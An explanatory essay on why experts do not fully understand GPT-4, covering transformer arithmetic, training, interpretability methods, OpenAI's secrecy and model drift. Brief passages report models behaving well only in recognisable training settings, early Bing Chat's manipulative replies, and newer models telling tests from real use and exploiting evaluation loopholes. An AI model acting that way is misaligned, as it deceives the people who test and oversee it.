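# Why experts do not fully understand GPT-4 and similar language models

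## What is GPT-4, and what would it mean to understand it?

GPT-4 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released in March 2023. A large language model is a neural network (a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers) that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then adapt it to follow instructions. GPT-4 takes in text and images and puts out text, including essays and working computer code. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam without specific training for it, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%.

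Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but developers still make them in broadly the same way and still face the puzzle that GPT-4 brought to public attention. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) began from the premise that "we still understand very little about how they work". That sentence is misleading on its own, because researchers know many things about these models exactly.

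### From text to the next token

GPT-4 is a transformer, a type of neural network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's dimensions, so the sizes given here are those of GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

A short question can illustrate the steps. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested GPT-2 Medium, an older and much smaller OpenAI model with 24 layers. They gave it one worked example (the capital of France is Paris) and then asked for the capital of Poland. The model had to supply the next word.

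Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. Each token has its own vector, a list of numbers that is 12,288 long in GPT-3. The numbers work like coordinates that place "cat" close to "dog" and "kitten". The model also adds numbers that encode each token's position in the text, because the later arithmetic would otherwise ignore word order.

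The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and every layer changes them in two steps. The attention step moves information between tokens. For each token the layer computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's vector by tables of weights (the adjustable numbers, also called parameters). It compares the query of one token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, multiplying them number by number and adding up, so that a large total means a good match. A function called softmax converts the totals into positive shares that sum to one, and the layer adds up the value vectors in those proportions. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues,

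Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens and d is the length of a key. Lee and Trott, in *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, give an invented illustration. In "John wants his bank to cash the", the query for "his" might match the key for "John", and information about John would then flow into the vector for "his". GPT-3 runs 96 such comparisons side by side in each layer, each with its own weights, which makes 9,216 for every token it predicts.

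The second step, the feed-forward step, treats each token's vector separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the vector, and the W's and b's are weights. The first multiplication feeds 49,152 neurons in GPT-3. A neuron is a unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in this original version of the design, outputs zero when the sum is negative. Its output for a particular text is its activation. The second multiplication turns these activations back into 12,288 numbers, which the layer adds to the vector it started from. By Lee and Trott's count, the feed-forward steps hold about 116 billion of GPT-3's 175 billion weights.

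After the final layer, one more multiplication gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next token.

Because each layer only adds to a running vector, Merullo and colleagues could apply that last operation early, after every layer, and see which word ranked highest. In the first layers, neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" moved in the ranking. By layer 18, the top word was "Poland". The feed-forward step of layer 19 then added a vector that changed the top word to "Warsaw", which stayed on top through the last layer. The prompt contains "Poland", and only attention carries information from one token to another, so attention must have brought the word to the position where the answer was due. "Warsaw" isn't in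 the prompt, so it came from the weights.

### How training sets the weights

A language model learns facts such as the capitals of countries during training, not from a table that someone typed in. At the start of pretraining, the long first phase, every weight is a random number. The training program gives the network a passage such as "I like my coffee with cream and", compares the network's probabilities with the word that follows ("sugar"), and uses calculus to find the small change to each weight that would have made the right word more likely. It makes those changes and repeats the process with another passage. GPT-3's training covered 300 billion tokens and took more than 300 billion trillion calculations, according to an OpenAI estimate that Lee and Trott cite. Throughout pretraining, the only objective is to predict the next token.

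A pretrained model continues text by predicting the next token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and describes how OpenAI addressed this in GPT-3. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Next, contractors ranked alternative answers from the model for about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the language model, using about 31,000 more prompts, so that its answers would get high scores from the reward model. This last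 stage gives the procedure its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4. The model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this stage, so OpenAI concluded that its exam abilities come mainly from pretraining. RLHF is the stage in which people express their wishes most directly, yet it seems to have shaped how GPT-4 answers more than what it can do, at least as measured by exams. Even in this stage, people only rank answers, and an algorithm turns the rankings into changes to the weights.

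A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. The developers of a language model choose the type of network, the broad kind of data and the training algorithm, but they do not design the mechanisms that form inside it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei credits Chris Olah, with whom he co-founded the AI company Anthropic, with the saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". OpenAI wrote in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge", and Anthropic (2025) wrote that the strategies its model Claude learns "arrive inscrutable to us". According to Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers can produce a model's capabilities without understanding the mechanisms behind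 them, and in almost all cases they do so.

The comparison with gardening is fair about how models are designed, but it understates how much access researchers have to them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers with a trained model can read every weight, record every activation for any prompt, and change either at will. Botanists don't have that kind of access to a tomato plant, nor do neuroscientists to a brain.

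### Three kinds of not knowing

The family of network, the arithmetic of each step and the training objective are therefore the parts that people know completely. The code fills only a few screens, according to Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, which acknowledges that researchers understand the models "perfectly well" at this level. Some specialists think this is enough to understand the models. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott recounts that a reviewer criticised his manuscript on the inner mechanisms of language models, arguing that the field already knew, more or less, how transformers work.

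The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) offer an answer to the reviewer in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They argue that one could in principle write out a whole model as a single enormous mathematical function, but the formula would still not explain why the model behaves as it does in a particular context. They call the belief that it would explain this the re-description fallacy. The Warsaw case supports their argument. All the multiplications in GPT-2 had been open to inspection for years before Merullo and colleagues identified one step, among a great many, that converts a country into its capital.

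People who say that experts do not understand GPT-4 may have any of three things in mind, and each has a different cure.

One reason experts do not fully understand GPT-4 is that OpenAI keeps some facts about it secret. For example, OpenAI published the number of weights in GPT-3 but withheld the number for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Trott notes that OpenAI's employees presumably have such details, even if no single person has all of them. Publishing them would quickly give outsiders the same information as the company's staff.

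The staff face a different gap, because nobody can interpret most of the model's computations. Microsoft researchers with early access asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code, and the result was crude but recognisable. They suspected that the model had memorised such a drawing, so they deleted the horn from the code, moved other body parts around, and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back. It put the horn in the right place. Lee and Trott, who retell the episode, add that this version had trained only on text and that no one has any real insight into how a model does this. The weights contain a procedure that relates code to the shape of an animal, but reading them does not reveal it, because they are unlabelled and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

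The remaining gap concerns abilities that nobody predicted or that nobody has yet found. Before training finished, OpenAI used far smaller models to forecast GPT-4's average error at predicting text with high accuracy, but it could not forecast everything the model would be able to do. Its example of capabilities that "remain hard to predict" was performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its expected value rather than by how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on the task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Some abilities were found only because a user tried something unusual. In March 2023 Millière typed a program for computing the 83rd Fibonacci number into a GPT model that had no tool for running code, and the model returned the correct number. It gave the wrong number when asked for it directly.

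Someone who could work out from a model's weights what it computes might also be able to list everything it can do, including abilities nobody has discovered. In practice, research on one of these questions often doesn't help answer the other. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's error without explaining any mechanism inside the model, and the discovery of the capital-city step in GPT-2 did not show what else that model could do.

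### What an explanation should allow

People can disagree about whether anyone understands GPT-4 simply because they mean different things by "understand". Sharkey and colleagues define understanding how a network reaches its decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical aims such as controlling it more precisely. Showing that a model will not do a certain thing is one of those aims, and it deserves its own test because so much of the worry about these systems is about whether that can be shown. A good explanation should therefore let people predict what the model does on new inputs, change its behaviour deliberately, and rule behaviours out.

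The Warsaw finding is a fair test case, because if the step in layer 19 really replaces a country with its capital, the vector it adds should work on other countries too. Merullo and colleagues inserted the vector into the model while it processed meaningless strings such as "table mug free China", in which nothing suggests capitals. "Beijing" became the model's top prediction. Across their full set of countries, the right capital rose on average from about tenth place to about third, and it came first in 21.3% of cases. In roughly 37% of cases the insertion had no real effect, and for Armenia the model produced "Vienna". A similar vector for capitalising words did better, with the right word first in 53.5% of cases. The experiment combines prediction with deliberate change, and it is real evidence of a mechanism, since a mere correlation would not carry over to nonsense text. But the results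 are patchy. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model never learned some of the rarer pairs well, and they found that the mechanism applies only where each item has exactly one partner, as a country has one capital.

The finding does not rule out other routes by which the model might produce a capital, including a wrong one. Ruling something out is a different kind of task, because a claim that a model never does something covers every possible input, and no number of trials can test them all. Amodei says that developers can put filters on a model, but there are a huge number of ways to trick it into revealing what it should not, and developers learn that a particular trick exists only when someone finds it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a modest form of assurance, in which researchers would list all the components of a network and check that none has to do with, say, biological weapons.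 That would require a complete list, which nobody has for a large model. The strict form of assurance is mathematical proof. By the beginning of 2025, researchers had managed, with great difficulty, to prove bounds on the accuracy of a single-layer transformer trained on an artificial task.

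## What did researchers say in 2023 that they did not know?

Within weeks of GPT-4's release, some of the people closest to such models wrote about what they could not explain. One such account, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023), appeared in April and addressed the lawmakers, advocates and scholars who had begun to take an interest in the technology. Samuel Bowman, who worked at New York University and Anthropic, wrote that, to the best of his understanding, its claims reflected views reasonably widely shared among the researchers developing the models, who were "largely based in private labs".

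### Bowman's eight claims

Several of the claims are about things researchers did know. Bowman argued that developers can forecast a model's overall performance before they train it, that models form internal representations of things like colours and the positions of objects in a story, and that human performance is not an upper limit on theirs. He also thought that developers have a good deal of control over the values a model expresses. The remaining claims describe what nobody could do in early 2023.

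Specific abilities tend to appear unpredictably as developers spend more on training. Bowman writes that a company that pays for a larger model is "buying a mystery box", because it can't reliably predict which abilities the model will have.

Bowman also argued that no reliable technique exists for steering a model. He accepted that careful prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produce useful systems, but wrote that these methods cannot guarantee that a model will behave appropriately in every plausible situation, or even that it will try to do so as far as its skills allow. He noted that many control techniques work better on larger models, at least for simple tasks, because those models handle human concepts better. But larger models can also better recognise the circumstances in which developers train them, and may learn to behave as wanted only in those circumstances. Bowman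 thought it likely that this kind of problem contributed to the bizarre, manipulative replies of the early Bing Chat, which Microsoft had tested extensively before launch.

Bowman also warned that brief interactions with a model are often misleading. A model may fail at a task and then do it correctly when the user rewords the request. Adding "think step by step" to a prompt can lead a model to solve whole categories of mathematics problems that it otherwise fails. A single success is also weak evidence of a general ability, because a model can memorise particular examples without learning a method that works in general. Bowman reprinted the unicorn that GPT-4 drew in code, but labelled it "potentially cherry-picked".

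Bowman wrote that experts "are not yet able to interpret the inner workings" of large language models, and compared the research to neuroscience with weak instruments. Researchers had coarse tools for testing whether a model represents a few specific kinds of information, such as how colours relate to one another, but no technique that could satisfactorily show "what kinds of knowledge, reasoning, or goals a model is using" when it answers.

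He concluded that any precise explanation of a model's behaviour would be too complex for a human to understand, because the models contain hundreds of billions of connections between artificial neurons, some of which are used many times while processing a single text. Researchers had also repeatedly adopted techniques that seemed to give insight but later turned out to be severely misleading. Asking the model for its reasoning did not help either, because the reasoning a model writes down does not reliably match the process that produced its answer.

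A language model's size makes a complete account of it hopeless for an unaided reader and makes good summaries slow and expensive to find, but it does not show that no good summaries exist. People understand many complicated things through summaries that leave out most of the detail. Merullo and colleagues could say what one step in GPT-2 contributes to the answer "Warsaw" without describing the rest of the network. The record of misleading techniques is more troubling than size, because it means that researchers may believe they have found a good summary when they haven't.

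Bowman cautioned readers about the quality of the evidence, including his own. In a closing discussion that he described as more speculative, with views "not necessarily broadly shared", he called the science of large language models especially immature. Natural language processing researchers had built their tools to measure how well computers use language, but many of the pressing questions about these models were not mainly about language. Many of the most cited papers had not appeared in peer-reviewed venues, and companies were limiting outsiders' access to the models. Surprising new claims therefore often rested on "messy, fallible science". He added that the established wisdom was often poorly supported too, so readers could not avoid the problem by ignoring new claims.

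Slightly earlier, on 31 March, a group based mainly at Renmin University of China had released a much longer review, *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). It mostly describes how developers build, adapt and test the models. On theory, the researchers list among the greatest mysteries how information "is distributed, organized, and utilized through the very large, deep neural network". They also call it mysterious that some abilities occur in large models but not in smaller ones, and write that formal theories to explain the abilities are still missing. Because some abilities seem to arrive suddenly at a certain size, they suggest that ideas from the study of phase transitions in nature might help.

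The Renmin group also gives a practical reason for this ignorance. The obvious way to find out which parts of training matter is to retrain the model many times, changing one thing each time, but this is very expensive for models of this size. Companies train most of these models and do not reveal many of the important details. The group's question is somewhat different from Bowman's. He asked what a finished model is doing when it answers, while they asked why training on more text with more weights should produce such abilities. Even a complete description of how one finished model works might not explain that.

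### How deleting a word can mislead

In September 2023 a third review, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), surveyed the methods researchers had for explaining what language models do. Its lead author is Haiyan Zhao of the New Jersey Institute of Technology, while Wayne Xin Zhao led the Renmin survey. Other papers often cite either work as "Zhao et al. (2023)", so checking the title helps tell them apart.

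Haiyan Zhao and colleagues separate local explanations from global ones. A local explanation describes how a model arrived at its output for one input, such as why it classified a film review as positive, while a global explanation describes what the parts of the model have learned and how it works overall. Their survey also separates models by how people adapt them to a task. In the older approach, developers take a pretrained model, typically with no more than a billion weights, and fine-tune it on labelled examples of a single task, such as sorting reviews. In the newer approach, which is used with GPT-4, the user describes the task in a prompt, although OpenAI had also fine-tuned GPT-4 to follow instructions in general.

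The division matters because many of the methods come from the older approach and transfer badly to the newer one. In the older approach, a model often gives a single label, and the explanation only has to account for that label. Some of these methods require too much computation to be feasible for models with hundreds of billions of weights. Others use a much simpler model to imitate the original model's behaviour near one input, and Haiyan Zhao and colleagues judge that no such simple model captures the reasoning of a large prompted model.

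Even on small models, the most intuitive kind of local explanation has problems. Feature attribution gives each word of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The simplest version deletes one word at a time and watches what happens:

R(xᵢ) = f(x) − f(x without xᵢ)

Here x is the text, f(x) is the model's output (such as the probability it assigns to a review being positive), and R(xᵢ) is the score of word number i. If deleting a word makes the output drop a lot, that word mattered.

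Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains either "good" or "great" and 0 otherwise. If the review is "good acting, great script", deleting either word alone changes nothing, because the other is still there. The method therefore gives both words a score of zero, although they are the only reason for the output. Haiyan Zhao and colleagues note that deleting words one by one assumes that each works independently of the others, but words in a sentence rarely do.

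One fix is to treat the words as players who share credit for a result, and to score them with the Shapley value from game theory. The method removes words in every possible combination and averages what each word adds. In the invented review, "good" raises the output by 1 when it is added first and by 0 when "great" is already present, so each word gets a sensible score of one half. Exact scores take a lot of computation, because a text of 20 words has 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, and each additional word doubles the number. In practice, researchers approximate the scores.

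The repair also does not settle what it means to remove a word. A program can replace the word with zeros, an average, or a random sample, and according to the survey, nobody knows how to choose correctly. The same problem arises in methods that delete nothing and instead use calculus to measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers representing each word. A popular variant, integrated gradients, adds up these sensitivities along a path from a neutral reference input to the real one. The result depends on the reference, and it is unclear how to choose one. The path also passes through combinations of numbers that correspond to no word.

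Another problem with deleting words is that the resulting sentence is unlike the text the model was trained on. The survey reproduces an example from a 2018 study by Feng and colleagues, in which a model answered a question with "Colorado Springs experiments". The researchers shortened the question until it made no sense to a human reader, and the model became more confident of the same answer. According to the deletion test, the missing words were irrelevant or even harmful, although a person would need them to understand the question. The model may have relied on some other cue and never needed those words, or its confidence may mean little when the input is garbled. The test gives the same result in both cases, and a user deciding whether to trust the answer needs to know which is true.

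Bowman had cited the same study among his examples of techniques that later proved misleading. Another example was using attention weights to identify which words mattered to the output. Several studies found that attention often fails to pick out the words that matter most for a prediction, or disagrees with other explanation methods. Other researchers replied that those tests were flawed, for instance because they altered the attention weights without retraining the model. Haiyan Zhao and colleagues attribute the dispute to the lack of well-established criteria for judging an explanation, and do not expect it to end soon.

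### No answer key

That lack is first in their list of research challenges, under the heading of explanation without ground truths. Ground truth is an independently known right answer used to check a method. For example, a program that identifies birds in photographs can be scored against photographs that ornithologists have labelled. Nobody has a similar set of correct explanations for a large language model, because those explanations are what researchers are trying to find, and the model's weights don't provide them because they are unlabelled.

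In the absence of an answer key, it is hard to design a method that reflects how the model really decides, hard to tell whether a given explanation is right, and hard to choose between two methods that disagree. Researchers have tried to get round this with indirect tests. Suppose that an explanation picks out a set of words r as the reason for a model's verdict j, and let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that the model gives to that verdict for the text x. Two common scores are

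comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words ought to lower the model's output. It should also have a sufficiency score near zero, because the important words alone ought to produce the same verdict. Suppose an explanation of the invented review names only the word "good". Removing "good" leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible score here. Keeping only "good" also leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible score. The two tests give this explanation opposite grades, even though the model is simple enough to describe in a sentence. Haiyan Zhao and colleagues report that in real comparisons, too, the explanation that ranks best on one such measure can rank worst on another. Both scores also work by deleting words, so they have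 the same weaknesses as the method they are supposed to check.

The survey proposes two ways forward, human evaluation and artificial datasets of explanations. It also distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, from faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model did. Human evaluation is a problem here because people can judge plausibility but cannot see faithfulness, so they may all be convinced by a false explanation. The survey itself notes that human evaluations usually neglect faithfulness.

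Artificial cases are a more promising way to test attribution methods. If researchers know that a model relies on a particular shortcut, such as a telltale word, they can check whether a method ranks that word among the most important. This tests the method against only one known fact about one model, so it doesn't show whether the method can be trusted on GPT-4, whose shortcuts no one has listed.

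Some of the other challenges in the survey make this one worse. Researchers had found that they could remove many attention heads (the parallel comparisons within a layer) from a model with 66 billion weights and lose little performance. If two heads do the same work, deleting either one will show no effect, just as with "good" and "great". The survey also notes that most studies examine only fully trained models, so they miss how an ability formed or whether a component is left over from an earlier stage of training.

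*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of models, still lists the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent challenge and finds that different methods use incompatible measures. It proposes testing methods jointly on five properties, including faithfulness, stability and whether the claimed causes are real. Shared tests would let researchers compare their results, but would not by themselves explain how the models work.

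### How representative were these statements?

None of these works counted how many researchers thought the models were opaque. Bowman cites two surveys of researchers, but the results he quotes concern other matters, such as whether AI might cause a catastrophe. In one survey, 51% of language-technology researchers agreed in spring 2022 that some important problems would require structure designed by experts, which suggests that the field was split on how far the current approach could go. Bowman gives no data for his statement that developers commonly saw the models as opaque, though he was well placed to know because he worked at Anthropic. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic studies interpretability and so has reason to present the problem as important, as do specialists in explainability like Haiyan Zhao's group. That objection applies less to the Renmin literature survey, which is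 mostly about building and using the models and also reported that the underlying principles were poorly understood.

The agreement is still weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be, because all three works review other people's research and rely partly on the same papers. Not everyone shared the view, as the objection from Sean Trott's reviewer shows.

After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments backed a series of international scientific assessments. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published in May 2024, describes scientific understanding of the inner workings, capabilities and effects on society of general-purpose AI as "very limited". It also reports "broad expert agreement" that improving this understanding should be a priority. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*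 (2025), states that developers "understand little about how their models operate internally". It says that existing interpretability techniques are unreliable and depend on major simplifying assumptions, and it leaves open whether studying a model's internal structure could ever provide guarantees of safety.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some leading developers have begun to use interpretability to supplement their tests of whether a model behaves as intended, and to monitor models while they run. This was not yet true when Bowman wrote in April 2023. But his main claim has held up better than one might expect after three years of work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds that current methods still leave many behaviours without a full explanation and are hard to apply to the largest models.

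The most recent international assessment is close to Bowman's other claims, though gloomier in one respect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It is a synthesis of research. The panel of nominees gave only technical feedback, and according to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor. The report describes capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems do well on some difficult tasks but fail at others that look simpler, so a few trials remain a poor guide to what a system can do. It also says it is hard to predict whether capabilities will keep improving at the recent pace.

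Bowman warned in 2023 that more capable models would be better at recognising the circumstances of their training. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests before release could miss dangerous capabilities. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

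## How much of the gap came from what OpenAI kept secret?

The technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 describes how the model was made in one short section. OpenAI disclosed the type of network, the training objective, the use of RLHF, and that the data was partly publicly available and partly licensed. It said it was withholding the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the amount of computation used in training, the construction of the dataset and the training method. It cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as its reasons, but did not say which mattered more or explain how knowing the number of weights would help someone do harm. OpenAI also said it planned to share further details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

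OpenAI's chart of how well it forecast GPT-4's error is a good example of the policy. It gives computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so a reader can check how well the curve fits but can't work out how much computation OpenAI used.

### Estimating the missing numbers

Outsiders have tried to estimate what OpenAI kept secret. The research institute Epoch AI maintains a public database of AI models, and in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* it estimates that GPT-4's training took "likely around 2e25 FLOP", or 20 trillion trillion calculations. That would be roughly 60 times as many as GPT-3 took.

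A common way to estimate such a figure uses the formula

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of calculations, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training. The 6 is there because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again.

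In 2023 an alleged leak of GPT-4's design spread online. According to the unconfirmed figures, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion weights, most of them in separate groups called experts, and uses only about 280 billion for any one token. The training data was supposedly about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats. At roughly six operations per weight used per token, training would have taken about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate. The match only weakly supports either number, because people who estimate GPT-4's computation may have used the leak.

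The same formula can be used to work backwards from the computation to the number of weights, N. Suppose someone trusts only the figure of 2 × 10²⁵ and assumes that OpenAI used its computation efficiently, which by a rule of thumb from 2022 means about 20 tokens for each weight. Then 6 × N × 20N = 2 × 10²⁵, and N is about 410 billion. One online estimate based on this kind of reasoning was 400 billion, with a range from 100 billion to 1 trillion. The leaked total is about four times that estimate for the same computation, and well outside the range, because the backward calculation assumes a model that uses all its weights for every token.

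The computation used to train later models is no easier to estimate. Epoch AI estimated the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores and labelled the result "low-precision". For GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, Epoch AI could only give a range from 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. In December 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) still had to rely on estimates of how much computation GPT-4's training took and how long it lasted.

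If OpenAI confirmed all these numbers, people could stop guessing them, but they would be no closer to knowing how GPT-4 determined where a unicorn's horn goes.

### What a text interface hides

OpenAI held back research more by keeping GPT-4's weights private than by not saying how many there are. Many of the methods that Zhao and colleagues describe require access to the model's internals. Computing integrated gradients requires the model's weights, and studying attention requires the attention weights. Outsiders are mostly limited to changing the prompt and reading the answer, the approach that gave "good" and "great" a score of zero each. Merullo and colleagues could not have run their Warsaw experiment on GPT-4, because they had to read and change the model's internal vectors.

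The Microsoft researchers who suspected that GPT-4 had memorised its drawing of a unicorn had to test this indirectly because they didn't have the training data to search.

Outsiders also lack the intermediate versions of GPT-4. OpenAI could compare the model before and after RLHF, which is how it knew that RLHF hardly affected exam scores. Copies saved during pretraining might show when an ability first appeared, and whether it came gradually or suddenly.

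### The changes between March and June 2023

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4 after releasing it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions by giving both the same questions, with the setting that controls randomness turned low.

| What Chen and colleagues measured in GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
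| Correctly counted "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Gave an opinion when a survey question asked for one | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Directly answered a sensitive question | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answered questions that combine several facts, using a search tool | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Passed a US medical exam question | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Wrote code that ran and passed its tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
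| Wrote code that passed once extra text was removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |

(A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits, over and over, eventually gives 1.)

Randomness alone is unlikely to explain changes of this size. Chen and colleagues checked this by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey. Between runs, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, but 27% changed between the two versions.

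The two rows on code show opposite trends, and they were at the centre of a dispute. The first version of the study reported only whether the code ran as delivered. The June version of GPT-4 had begun to put quotation marks around its code, probably so that it would display neatly in a chat window, and these made the code fail. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct, so the newer version was penalised for formatting meant to be helpful. When Chen and colleagues later added that check, the results showed an improvement instead of a collapse. The drop in code that ran as delivered still mattered to anyone whose software passed GPT-4's output straight to another program.

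Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed that every number in the original prime test was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite", so they judged both equally bad. Chen and colleagues then added composites to their test, and the March version still scored 84%. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, most of which have a small factor. The March version may have correctly classified even numbers such as 16,450 while guessing on harder ones. Both teams agree about the June version, which called about 99% of the numbers in the revised test composite and would therefore score about 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites.

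Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that a change in behaviour need not mean a loss of ability. Pretraining gives a model its abilities, and developers don't repeat it for every update because it takes months. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it can bring out an ability or suppress it. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse. The size of the drift also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues note that *ChatLog* (2023), a project that recorded ChatGPT's answers to benchmark questions monthly and daily, had found mostly small shifts, below 5%.

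OpenAI dated its versions, so developers knew that a model had been updated but not what had changed. The software developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker, yet in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced* he called the lack of release notes perhaps "the biggest story here". OpenAI also kept old versions available for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, so later researchers could not repeat an experiment on the same model. The problem continued after GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

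Release notes would have helped these users, but they may not have explained the changes. The June version often answered just "No" to prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version had given. Chen and colleagues link many of the drops in performance to a weaker tendency to follow instructions, but this describes a pattern in the answers and doesn't identify what in the new training caused it. OpenAI could have listed every example it used for fine-tuning without knowing that they would have this side effect.

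### What developers disclose now

Disclosure has not improved much since 2023. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they publish about their main model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average of about 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

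Some of the fall comes from a harder test. Wan and colleagues replaced or revised most of the indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and made several stricter. They also had to collect information themselves on six companies that did not submit a report. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

OpenAI lost 14 points in a year on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Among the six companies in all three editions, it fell from second place to second-to-last. It earned at most 3 of the 34 points for the resources that go into a model, such as data and computation, and none for information about the model itself, including its size and architecture. Amazon, Google and xAI also earned no points for model information, so withholding it, which seemed notable in 2023, is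 now common among large developers. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), on Stanford's latest AI Index, adds that developers rarely share their training code.

EU law now requires developers to disclose some of this information, but most of it does not reach the public. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models must document details such as the architecture, the number of weights, the training method, the origin of the data and the computation used, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also give companies that build products on a model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models do not have to provide the documentation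 or inform these companies unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that.

### Would openness have solved the problem?

Secrecy is not the main reason that experts don't understand GPT-4. Its developers don't understand it either, and the same is true of people who study similar models with public weights. OpenAI's staff had the weights, the data and every saved version, yet researchers at the company wrote in 2025 that very little is known about how such models work. Anthropic says much the same about its own models.

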